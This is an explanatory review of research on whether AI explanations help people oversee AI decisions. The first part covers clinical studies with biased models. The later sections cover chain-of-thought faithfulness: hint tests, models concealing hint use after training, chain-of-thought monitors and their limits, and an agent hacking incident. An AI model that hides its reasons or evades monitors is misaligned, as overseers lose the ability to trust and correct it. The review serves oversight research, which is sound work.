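Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan ran the hospital experiment in 2022 and early 2023 and published it in the medical journal JAMA later in 2023. The 457 participants were physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treated hospital patients in 13 US states. Each read nine vignettes describing patients with acute respiratory failure. Each vignette gave the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. For each patient, the clinicians judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were causes.

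The first two vignettes came without AI and measured the clinicians' unaided accuracy. The next six came with an AI model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from biased ones. The last came with advice from an imaginary colleague. The team randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps alongside the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the team trained a network to predict age from the X-ray and presented its output to the clinicians as a prediction of pneumonia. In the published example, the biased model's heat map highlights the collarbones, chest bones and vertebrae, because bones lose density with age, while the standard model's map highlights part of the lung.

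Without AI, clinicians got 73.0% of their answers right (95% confidence interval 68.3% to 77.8%). The table shows how this changed.

| Predictions from | Heat map | Change in accuracy, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | No | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model | Yes | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased models | No | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased models | Yes | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

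A loss of 11.3 points is about one more wrong answer per clinician, out of the nine answers each gave with the biased models. The Hospitalist, a news publication for hospital doctors, reports that the loss came mainly from lower specificity, meaning clinicians more often diagnosed a disease the patient didn't have.

The heat maps reduced the loss by 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). A worthwhile benefit is still possible, since a reduction of 7.2 points would have undone nearly two thirds of the harm. The maps very probably didn't undo all of it, because the full loss of 11.3 points is outside the interval. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the explanations had "seemingly no effect" on overreliance, which is slightly stronger than the evidence supports.

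The heat maps added about 1.5 points with the standard model, slightly less than with the biased models. If clinicians had treated the strange maps as a warning, the maps should have made far more difference when the model was biased.

Jabbour says the team expected the fault to be obvious. Noticing that a supposed pneumonia detector was highlighting bone should have been enough, even without working out that the model was estimating age. But clinicians may have taken the highlighting for noise, or looked only at the prediction. Some may have agreed with the model for their own reasons, since pneumonia is a believable diagnosis for an 80-year-old who can't breathe properly. The accuracy figures don't show which of these happened.

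Ignoring an odd heat map is sometimes justified. In the watermark retest described earlier, networks trained on images without watermarks still produced maps that highlighted one. A clinician who had often seen odd maps from good models might reasonably start to ignore them.

The study has some limits. It took place online, with no real patients, and the participants were younger than average. They were clinicians who decide on treatment, and other specialists might have understood the heat maps better. Everyone saw the unaided vignettes first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the comparison with unaided accuracy. That order shouldn't have biased the comparison between clinicians with and without heat maps, because the team assigned them at random. The image models are several years old, so the study is better evidence about how clinicians read heat maps than about the quality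 of current diagnostic AI.

### A bar-exam model that failed every Black man

Jabbour's clinicians could see evidence of the model's bias. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) deliberately withheld such evidence from participants in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*. Their model predicted whether law graduates would pass the bar exam, which they need to practise as lawyers in the United States. It predicted that every Black man would fail and that everyone else would pass.

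This discriminatory rule was 93.7% accurate on records of about 20,000 candidates from the 1990s. A model that predicted a pass for everyone would have been more accurate, because 94.8% of the candidates passed. The two models differ only on Black men, whom the rule predicted would fail. The gap of 1.1 percentage points is about 220 candidates, so roughly 220 more Black men must have passed than failed, which means the rule was wrong about most of the people it predicted would fail.

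Correll and colleagues recruited people online and showed each of them eight candidates with the model's predictions. Participants had to judge whether each candidate would pass. The final sample of 83 people saw one of three versions of the explanation:

- **Bare version (28 people):** the candidate's profile, the prediction and some information about who built the model.
- **Version with accuracy figures (27 people):** the same, plus statistics on the model's performance.
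- **Full version (28 people):** all of that, plus charts of the candidate's scores on each feature and short profiles of the three most similar candidates.

All the added information was accurate, but none of it revealed the rule. The charts covered every feature in the data, including grades and class rank, so a reader could easily think the model used them. The profiles of similar candidates gave their real exam results instead of the model's predictions. A reader could therefore see that a similar Black man had passed and not learn that the model would have failed him.

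People who saw the full version agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the other two groups combined. They also relied on it more when it was wrong. Following the model accounted for 89.3% of their mistakes about candidates, compared with 75.3% in the other groups. Their average trust score was 25.3, compared with 16.8 among people who saw the bare version.

The results on fairness were less clear. On a scale from 1 to 7, people who saw the bare version rated the model's fairness with respect to race at 3.9 on average, and each of the other groups rated it at 4.8. The differences in ratings of gender bias, general bias and ethics were not statistically significant. In written answers, 12 of the 28 people who saw the bare version raised problems with race or gender, and fewer people in the other groups did.

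Nobody in any group fully identified what the model used. Three people were partly right, and two of the answers that Correll and colleagues quote mention "race" and "family income". People who saw the bare version also failed, so the extra detail can't be the main reason nobody found the rule. They had only eight predictions to work from and no direct information about which features mattered.

A correct feature attribution would have helped here. Let 1 stand for a predicted pass and 0 for a predicted fail, and suppose SHAP explains a Black man's result against a baseline of a white woman. Changing only race or only gender leaves the output at 1, because the model passes Black women and white men. Changing both lowers it to 0. SHAP assigns the whole drop to whichever feature it changes second, so race and gender each average −0.5 across the two orders. All other features, including grades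 and class rank, get zero. Those numbers would show an overseer that something was badly wrong. The same method would give zero to every feature for a white man, so it matters which candidates the overseer looks at.

The experiment doesn't include a fair model, so it is hard to know how far the detail hid the discrimination. The detail may instead have made people more likely to agree with any model. That would still be a problem, because people would accept bad models more often, but they would also accept good ones more often. The groups were small, and the participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the results may not carry over to people who decide on admissions for a living.

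The two studies suggest different remedies. The clinicians in Jabbour's study had a heat map that showed the model using the wrong part of the X-ray, and they needed to recognise the fault and act on it. Training or a clearer display might have helped them. In the bar-exam study, training would not have helped people find race and gender in the explanation, because the display didn't show which features drove the prediction. The developer would have had to disclose other information.

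### Convincing sentences about wrong diagnoses

An explanation can also mislead when it contains true statements about the patient. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, tested this with 85 doctors and medical students who had trained in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant assessed 80 X-rays with advice from an AI that was right about 70% of the time. They saw 20 X-rays with the advice alone, 20 with a heat map added, 20 with a written explanation added, and 20 with both.

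The same image classifier, a DenseNet neural network, produced all the advice, though the participants thought they were using four different models. Grad-CAM produced the heat maps, and a text generator trained on real radiology reports wrote the sentences. The generator received the classifier's diagnosis and the image features, then wrote a sentence supporting the diagnosis in the confident style of a radiologist, whether the diagnosis was right or wrong.

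Three radiologists rated how much correct clinical information each explanation contained, which is different from faithfulness. A sentence might correctly describe a shadow in the lower left lung even if the model had not used the shadow or the shadow was a sign of another disease.

On average, no form of explanation significantly changed accuracy. But when the AI was wrong, people were 6.2 points less accurate with written explanations alone than with heat maps, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. The risk was greatest when the text contained relatively correct information, which made people 10.1% more likely to agree with the wrong advice than if they had seen no explanation. In one example, participants tended to accept the AI's wrong suggestion of bleeding in the lungs, which came with explanations that the radiologists rated highly.

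The opposite mistake also occurred, as heat maps containing a lot of wrong information made some people reject correct advice from the AI. Text did less harm in these cases because people tended to accept the advice whatever the text said. Overall, they agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time when they saw text alone and 63.8% of the time otherwise.

Combining text with a heat map worked best when right advice came with a good explanation or wrong advice came with a poor one. In those cases, people were 6.3 points more accurate than with no explanation. An overseer can't count on having such a case, because recognizing one requires knowing whether the advice is right, and an overseer who knew that wouldn't need the explanation. However, the average effect of zero may understate the benefit in ordinary use. Kayser and colleagues chose cases to include a full range of explanation quality, and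 they note that wrong advice usually comes with worse explanations. The helpful combinations might therefore be more common in a hospital than they were in the study.

People's preferences were a poor guide to which explanations protected them from mistakes. On average, they ranked written explanations best and heat maps worst, below no explanation. They thought the model with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the two were equally accurate. A hospital that asked its staff to choose between these displays could easily end up with text alone, which led to the worst results when the AI was wrong.

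Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, found a similar imbalance in a randomised trial with 111 medical students. Misleading AI explanations significantly lowered the students' diagnostic accuracy, while correct explanations did not significantly raise it compared with no explanation. After a misleading explanation, students were not reliably more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, so telling them to double-check when they felt unsure would have missed many mistakes.

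### Experience as protection

More experienced doctors may be harder to mislead. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians. The public judged whether moles were cancerous, while the physicians had the harder task of listing the skin diseases that might explain an image. Participants saw an AI prediction with its confidence level, either alone or with one of three explanations: similar images, a heat map or an explanation written by a large language model.

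All the explained versions improved the public's accuracy. Zewe reports in the MIT article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that this was largely because people deferred to a model that was usually right. They deferred most to the written explanations, which they found more convincing when vague. When the AI was wrong, the written explanations reduced accuracy the most, by about 21% according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. These explanations also made people more confident in their wrong answers.

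The physicians' accuracy stayed steady when the AI was wrong, even when it gave a convincing explanation. But they also did best with the prediction alone, so the explanations were not the reason. Orson Xu, the lead researcher, thinks physicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against it, whereas a member of the public may use the explanation to form an opinion.

The two groups did different tasks, which could explain part of the difference between them. Medical students did the same task as the physicians, so comparing those two groups gives stronger evidence for the role of experience. Columbia DBMI reports that the students deferred noticeably more to wrong advice than the physicians did.

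These physicians held steady while Jabbour's clinicians lost 11 points, and that difference is harder to explain. The diseases and tasks were different, and Jabbour's group also included nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Respiratory failure may also leave more room for doubt than a skin image does, which would give a confident prediction more influence. Neither study varied these factors, so we can't tell whether they account for the difference. In both studies, explanations gave clinicians little protection against wrong advice.

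Zewe also reports that people deferred more to the AI when they saw its explanation before trying to make a diagnosis themselves. The researchers suggest that an AI tool could make users enter their own diagnosis before it offers other possibilities. This would be easy to try, and it doesn't depend on the explanation being faithful. It would probably help doctors more than patients, because a patient with no medical training may not have a useful first guess.

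### Where explanations have helped

Some studies have found that explanations improve clinicians' decisions. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024) compared the diagnoses of 51 dermatologists when they saw only an AI's predictions and when they also saw explanations. With explanations, their balanced accuracy, which averages the scores on melanomas and on harmless moles, rose from 77.8% to 81.0%, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.018). More experienced dermatologists gained about as much as less experienced ones.

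The explanations in that study resembled a dermatologist's own reasoning, which may be why they were easier to use than a bare heat map. But a gain in average accuracy doesn't show that the dermatologists became better at spotting the AI's mistakes, because they may have just followed the AI more often.

A made-up example shows the difference. Suppose a question has two possible answers and an AI gives the right one for 80 of 100 patients. Doctors follow its advice for 70% of patients, whether it is right or wrong. They answer correctly for 56 patients by following good advice and for 6 by rejecting bad advice, or 62 in all. Now suppose explanations lead them to follow the AI for 80% of patients, again whether it is right or wrong. They answer correctly for 64 patients by following good advice and for 4 by rejecting bad advice, or 68 in all. Their accuracy has risen by six percentage points,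 although they are no better at telling good advice from bad.

The same explanations do harm where the AI is usually wrong. If it is right about only 30 of 100 patients, as a biased model might be for one age group, the doctors' score falls from 42 (21 + 21) to 38 (24 + 14). A trial that reported only average accuracy on ordinary patients would not reveal this. To show that explanations support oversight, researchers need to measure responses to good and bad advice separately and find that explanations make people follow good advice more and bad advice less.

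*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* reports that physicians were most accurate when AI advice came with annotations on the image. But all the advice was correct, so anything that persuaded physicians to accept it would have raised their scores.

*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) describes a more informative trial, published in The Lancet Digital Health. Fifty expert radiologists and 75 less experienced clinicians looked for bleeding in 50 head scans without AI, with AI predictions, and with both AI predictions and annotated images. The AI was right in 80% of cases. When its advice was correct and came with annotations, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times as high as without AI (95% confidence interval 1.49 to 2.28). If participants were right 80% of the time without AI, this would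 raise their accuracy to about 88%.

That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the annotations, because it also includes the benefit of being told the right answer. Participants rated the annotated version as more useful than predictions alone, but Kayser and colleagues found that people can prefer an explanation that makes them less accurate when the AI is wrong.

The best reason to want persuasive explanations also comes from this trial, in which clinicians lost more accuracy by rejecting correct advice than by accepting wrong advice. An annotation that shows where a small bleed is could save a patient whose radiologist would otherwise have dismissed the AI's finding. But the size of this effect probably depends on the mix of correct and wrong advice. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, clinicians have four chances to reject correct advice for every chance to accept wrong advice.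 The balance could be different in a hospital where a model had a serious hidden bias.

Adding explanations to an AI's predictions can bring little further benefit. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding SmoothGrad heat maps raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of the studies it covered, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias. One of the eight found that counterfactual explanations produced greater understanding, trust and satisfaction than LIME or LRP, but its 118 participants were not medical experts.

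A second review, Vanderbilt University's *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence assisted decision making in medicine* (2026), covered 45 studies of clinicians using AI. It found that explanations can increase clinicians' trust in AI, including their trust in wrong recommendations. It recommends that researchers study "appropriate trust", which is a better target than trust alone. The bar-exam model is an example of why, since its full explanation greatly increased trust.

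### Showing how the model did on similar cases

People may not need to know what a model uses to reject its bad advice. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) reports a controlled study in which 272 participants saw information about an AI's performance in one of five forms. Showing participants how the AI had performed on similar earlier cases improved their decisions, especially when the AI was wrong but confident, whereas telling them its overall accuracy did not.

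This fits the bar-exam experiment, where the overall accuracy of 93.7% was correct but gave people almost no information about how the model treated Black men. The full version of that explanation included similar candidates and their real results, but not the model's predictions for them. With those predictions, someone looking at a Black man's profile might have seen that the model had predicted failure for similar Black men who passed.

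A record of a model's results on similar patients depends on how the hospital defines "similar". If a model tends to misdiagnose pneumonia in patients over 80, showing its results for other patients of that age could reveal the problem. Matching patients by symptoms instead would mix old and young patients, which might make the pattern hard to see. The hospital also needs the earlier patients' correct diagnoses, which can take time to establish, and a new model has no record.

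Participants in Wang's study made better decisions but did not report understanding the AI any better. A doctor could use this kind of information to overrule a bad prediction for one patient, but the hospital would still have to find out why the model was wrong before anyone could fix it.

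## Language models' own accounts of why they answered

In the X-ray study by Kayser and colleagues, one model made the diagnosis and a second wrote the explanation, but a language model can do both. Its chain of thought comes before its answer but may not show everything that led to the answer. Researchers test this by putting a hint in a question and checking whether the chain of thought mentions it. The tested models often follow a hint without mentioning it, though the rate depends heavily on the model, the hint and how the researchers count.

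### The hint test

The test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint towards a particular wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how many of those chains of thought acknowledge the hint as a reason for the answer.

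This is a planted-flaw test in which researchers plant the flaw in the prompt instead of the model. Since the answer changed when the hint appeared, the hint was probably the cause, and a faithful account should mention it. The result is

acknowledgement rate = (switches to the hinted answer that acknowledge the hint) / (all switches to the hinted answer).

Suppose researchers ask a model 500 questions with and without a hint, and it switches to the hinted answer on 120 of them. If its chain of thought acknowledges the hint in 84 of those 120 cases, the acknowledgment rate is 84/120, or 70%.

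The other 36 cases may not all be failures. A model's answers can vary from run to run, so perhaps 20 of the 120 switches would have happened without the hint. If the chains of thought for those 20 don't mention the hint, the omission is accurate, and 84% of the chains of thought for the 100 switches that the hint caused do mention it. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog* (2026) accounts for this variation by running each question 200 or 500 times, depending on the model, both without a hint and with each of three hints.

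The test also leaves out questions where the hint only confirmed an answer the model had already given. It covers only the influences that researchers thought to plant, so a model that acknowledged every hint could still give men and women different medical advice without mentioning it. The test also doesn't show what a model would write if it had a reason to hide the hint. One benchmark addresses this problem with models trained to give false reasons.

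Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways a chain of thought can be unfaithful. First, a model can settle on an answer and then write a justification for it. This is the only one of the three that the hint test detects. Second, a model can need the text to compute the answer even though the words don't describe the computation. Researchers look for this by damaging the chain of thought and checking whether the answers get worse. Third, a model can hide information in its choice of words. Researchers look for this by rewording the chain of thought without changing its apparent meaning. If the answers get worse, the exact wording carried information that a reader couldn't see.

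Two papers established the hint test. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) added biases to prompts, for example by attributing an answer to an authority figure. The models' answers shifted, but their explanations did not mention the bias. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tried six kinds of hint on two newer models. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in those tests Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so a long explanation is not necessarily a complete one.

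### Twelve open-weight models

Those figures covered only two models. Young tested 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on 300 questions from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and 198 from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. One hint only reordered the options and changed few answers. The other five produced 10,276 switches to the hinted answer, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each chain of thought depended on the hint.

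By that measure, acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The kind of hint also made a large difference.

| What the hint told the model | Switches | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data tags around the question give this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
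| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer from the key without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The two hints that models acknowledged least are the ones most likely to come up in ordinary use. A hospital would want to know if a model had agreed with a diagnosis because the prompt said a senior doctor favoured it, and the chain of thought might well not mention that. Young suggests that training may encourage models to point out cheating, while admitting deference may conflict with training to reason independently. The experiment didn't test either idea.

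Larger models did not reliably score higher. Two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56.3% and 81.0%. Newer models from DeepSeek and from Alibaba's Qwen family scored higher than older ones from the same developer, but this comparison covers only two pairs of models.

These rates apply to the chain of thought, which many users never see. Young also searched the chains of thought and the final answers for keywords such as "professor" and "grader". On average, about 87.5% of the chains of thought contained such a word, compared with about 28.6% of the answers. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93.0% of its chains of thought and in none of its answers. DeepSeek-R1 was more consistent, mentioning it in 95.5% of its chains of thought and 72.5% of its answers.

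Young describes this as models suppressing what they have recognised, which goes further than the evidence. The prompt asked the model to select one option, and an answer with a letter and a one-line justification would count as leaving out the hint. Whatever the cause, someone who reads only the answer usually can't tell that a hint influenced it, even when the chain of thought shows that it did.

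### How DeepSeek-R1 scored both 39% and 74.8%

DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate was 39% in Anthropic's study and 74.8% in Young's. Young gives three likely reasons.

Young's hints were more explicit than Anthropic's. For instance, Young's hint about the grader was in plain English, while Anthropic's was a snippet of Python code. A model may be more likely to mention a hint that is spelled out. The model itself may also have differed, because Young used R1 through an online service that may have updated it since the earlier study. The two studies also used different rules for deciding what counts as an acknowledgement.

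In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) measured how much that rule matters by applying three rules to the same 10,276 chains of thought. The first searched for 38 patterns of words. The second did the same search, then passed the cases without a match to a panel of three language models. The third was Claude Sonnet 4's judgement.

| Model | Word search | Word search and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
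|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6% | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5% | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5% | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| All 12 models | 74.4% | 82.6% | 69.7% |

The main difference is between mentioning a hint and admitting to using it. Suppose a chain of thought mentions that a professor favours B, says the model will work the problem out independently, and arrives at B. A word search would count this as an acknowledgement, but a strict judge would not. The strict judgement is better supported here, because the model gave a different answer when the prompt didn't mention the professor. If 24 of the 84 acknowledgements in the invented example were like this, the rate would fall from 70% to 50%.

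Hints about a professor produced most of the disagreement. The word search and panel classified 883 chains of thought as acknowledging the hint when Claude Sonnet 4 classified them as not doing so, and the reverse happened twice. Some of the other disagreements may have arisen because the panel received only the first 4,000 characters of each chain of thought and could have missed a later acknowledgement.

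Changing the rule moves DeepSeek-R1's score by 20 percentage points, so a difference in judging could explain a good part of the 36-point gap between the studies. But both studies used a Claude model as the judge. Neither varied the hints, model version and judging instructions separately, so nobody knows how much each contributed to the gap.

The ranking of models also depends on the judging method. *Lie to Me* describes the rankings as stable across methods, but in the companion paper Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models under the word search and panel, and seventh under Claude Sonnet 4. A hospital that required a rate of 80% would accept that model under one method and reject it under the other.

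### Newer models and hints that need working out

In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, published in October, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) gave simple and complex hints to 11 models. These included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are among the newest models tested this way in a published comparison. The simple hint was an answer in a data tag. The complex hint was a sum that the model had to solve to find the suggested answer. For example, the hint might be the remainder when X + D is divided by 4, with A standing for 0, B for 1 and so on. If X is 23 and D is 3, the total is 26, the remainder is 2, and the hint points to C.

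The study tested each model on 60 questions that it could usually answer correctly, which makes it less likely that a model took the hint because it was stuck. The main measure also allows for chance:

concealed following = (share of questions where the model gives the hinted answer without acknowledging the hint) − (share where it gives that answer with no hint).

With simple hints, this ranged from 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B to 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, it was close to zero for most models but 5 points for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed complex hints fairly often, but it almost always wrote out the calculation.

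This agrees with an argument Google DeepMind researchers made in 2025. If a model has to write a calculation down to do it, it leaves a trace whenever it acts on the result. Dangerous tasks such as planning a cyberattack tend to need a lot of reasoning, so a monitor may see more of the reasoning behind them than simple hint tests suggest.

The experiment doesn't show why a model ignores a complex hint, an important gap that Dhoot and colleagues acknowledge. The model may be unable to solve the hint silently, or solving it openly may make the model less likely to use it. Models also differ in what they can solve silently. Most of those tested needed to write out their working to multiply multi-digit numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 was almost as accurate without doing so.

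Models usually wrote out their working even when they didn't need to. With each type of complex hint, every model followed the hint without mentioning it on at most 30% of questions. This is encouraging, but if nothing forces a model to show its working, further training could stop it from doing so.

Dhoot and colleagues found some evidence that training changes how openly a model reports using a hint. They gave simple hints to OLMo-3, a model whose developer publishes versions from different stages of training. After training on example answers, the model often worked out the right answer, noted that the hint was different, and wrote that it would go with the hint. After the next stage, which trains a model to prefer better responses over worse ones, it followed hints less often. When it did follow one, it was more likely to construct an argument for the hinted answer and present it as its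 own. The share of hint-following answers that concealed the hint's influence rose from 43% to 57%. A developer who measured only how often the model followed hints would have seen an improvement. The study covered only one model family, and other training methods may have different effects.

For even newer models, most of the evidence comes from the developers. Davies and Bearman reviewed what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was less faithful than an earlier model's in some situations. Anthropic's audits still found unfaithful reasoning, although less of it in more powerful models. Google DeepMind doesn't routinely include faithfulness tests in its safety reports. None of these developers publishes tests for all three kinds of unfaithfulness, and they measure it differently, so their results can't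 show whose models give the most faithful accounts.

### Whether reasoning helps readers catch mistakes

Readers often want to know whether an answer is right, which is a simpler question than why the model gave it. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether reasoning helps people judge this. The participants, in five groups of 25, were high-school graduates who knew some science but mostly could not solve the problems, which came from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight of DeepSeek-R1's answers, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment.

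| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues' figures don't fully support their conclusion that chains of thought persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are right. People who saw the full chain of thought accepted right answers more often than people who saw no explanation, but accepted wrong answers about as often. Wrong answers made up 41.9% of the answers they accepted, compared with 47.3% for people who saw no explanation. People who saw the one-sided argument accepted both right and wrong answers more often, which fits the paper's conclusion better.

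Presenting both sides looks most promising for oversight, because people who saw both accepted the fewest wrong answers. But each percentage is based on about 100 judgements, so differences between groups have a margin of error of roughly 14 percentage points. The drop in wrong answers accepted, from 54.2% to 46.9%, could easily be chance. With the full chain of thought, people accepted 75.0% of right answers, up from 60.4%, which barely exceeds that margin.

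The study shows most clearly that people can find an explanation of an AI's reasoning helpful even when it could not have described that reasoning. Participants said whether each explanation helped them understand how DeepSeek-R1 reached its answer. The one-sided argument did best, with 83.0% saying yes, and the full chain of thought did worst, at 56.5%. But R1 did not write the one-sided argument. The researchers gave R1's answer to another model, which had no information about how R1 reached it, and told that model to explain why the answer was correct.

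Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that explanations could raise confidence without raising accuracy. In the first of three experiments, 27 students worked on visual puzzles, each a pattern with a missing picture. They answered alone, then saw an AI's answer, then an explanation, and could change their own answer each time. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, stayed about the same when they saw the answer and rose from 3.61 to 3.81 after the explanation.

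The first version of the paper called this kind of result a "Persuasion Paradox", meaning that fluent explanations make people more confident and more reliant on AI without reliably making them more accurate. Some of the evidence came from a second experiment with similar puzzles, in which the AI got four out of every ten wrong. People who read a language model's explanations rejected a wrong answer and found the right one 16.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for people who instead saw the probability that an AI assigned to each option.

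The revised version keeps both figures but reports that the differences across the groups that saw AI advice were not statistically significant (p = 0.055). With 20 people in each group and four AI mistakes per person, the two rates correspond to 13 and 30 recoveries out of 80. The p-value is close enough to the usual threshold that a real difference remains quite possible. But the two groups also saw predictions from different AI models, so even a significant difference might have come from the particular mistakes those models made rather than from the form of the explanation.

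In the third experiment, explanations did help. Eighty students answered logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Students who saw only the AI's answer were right 48.5% of the time, compared with 72.5% for those who also read a language model's explanation. The students who read explanations also recovered from more of the AI's mistakes (47.5% against 27.5%). The accuracy gain was clearly significant, but the evidence on recovery is less certain because Cohen and colleagues report the same test statistic for both, which may be a copying error.

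Explanations may have worked better here because readers could check them. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a careful reader can compare each step of an argument with the text. By contrast, the students in the visual experiments had to turn sentences back into shapes, and Palod and colleagues chose problems that participants mostly couldn't solve. Cohen and colleagues changed the AI model as well as the task, so we can only guess that checking made the difference. Even with the LSAT explanations, people failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

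Other studies mostly found that explanations made people follow the AI more. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people relied more on a language model's answers when the model explained them, whether the answers were right or wrong. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reports a study of people who screened real entries to a social-impact competition. A language model's recommendations improved their decisions, but adding a written explanation only made them follow the recommendations more often, with no further improvement.

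None of these reader studies tested whether people could tell what the model had used. A person can check that an argument is valid without learning whether the model relied on it. A model that used a hint may still write an argument for the hinted answer that looks sound.

### The case for monitoring incomplete reasoning

Many safety researchers accept that chains of thought are incomplete but still want to monitor them. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, describe monitoring as a new but fragile opportunity for AI safety. Davies and Bearman count it among the most effective ways to oversee current systems.

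The case for monitoring a model's chain of thought rests on the difference between explaining an answer and detecting misbehaviour. A monitor, usually another AI model, reads the chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour, such as a plan to cheat or to disable a safeguard. An incomplete account can be enough for this, as long as such signs appear more often when the model misbehaves than when it behaves well.

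A chain of thought can help an overseer even if it doesn't reveal every case of cheating. Suppose an AI agent carries out 1,000 tasks and cheats on 20 of them. Its chain of thought reveals the cheating in 12 of the 20, and a monitor that reads it flags those 12 along with 5 of the 980 honest tasks. Cheating then occurs in 12 of the 17 flagged tasks, or 71%, compared with 2% of all tasks. The 983 unflagged tasks still include 8 with cheating, or 0.8%, so an unflagged chain of thought makes cheating less likely but doesn't rule it out.

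A written plan to cheat is rare in a model that isn't cheating, so finding one in a chain of thought is strong evidence of cheating. The heat maps in the watermark retest were weaker evidence, because they highlighted a watermark about as strongly whether or not the network had learned to use it.

Davies and Bearman discuss the hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They call it arguably the most significant publicly acknowledged example of AI agents acting without permission. OpenAI has said that its chain-of-thought monitor would probably have caught the activity if it had been running. This is the company's own judgement after the event, but it concerns real misbehaviour rather than a hint in an exam question.

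A monitor that reads only the agent's actions might catch the same misbehaviour. Davies and Bearman therefore want developers to report how much the chain of thought adds. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all publish such comparisons, but they use different tasks and measures.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) defends models' explanations on other grounds. It proposes that a faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do with a similar input. In its test, an observer sees a model's answer to one question, with or without the explanation, and predicts its answer to a related question. The paper finds that explanations improve these predictions. For many purposes, this standard is more useful than whether the explanation mentions a hint, because an overseer often needs to know what the model will do next. But an explanation that leaves out a feature the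 model relies on can still produce good predictions if none of the related questions changes that feature.

Monitoring may become less useful as models improve. OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra, quoted in the LessWrong post *Astra is hard to monitor*, describes a decrease in how much incriminating information the chain of thought contains when the model misbehaves. Davies and Bearman add that Astra can complete many more tasks without a chain of thought and is much better than earlier OpenAI models at controlling what it writes in one. A model probably needs that control to hide its reasons deliberately, though it won't necessarily use it to hide anything.

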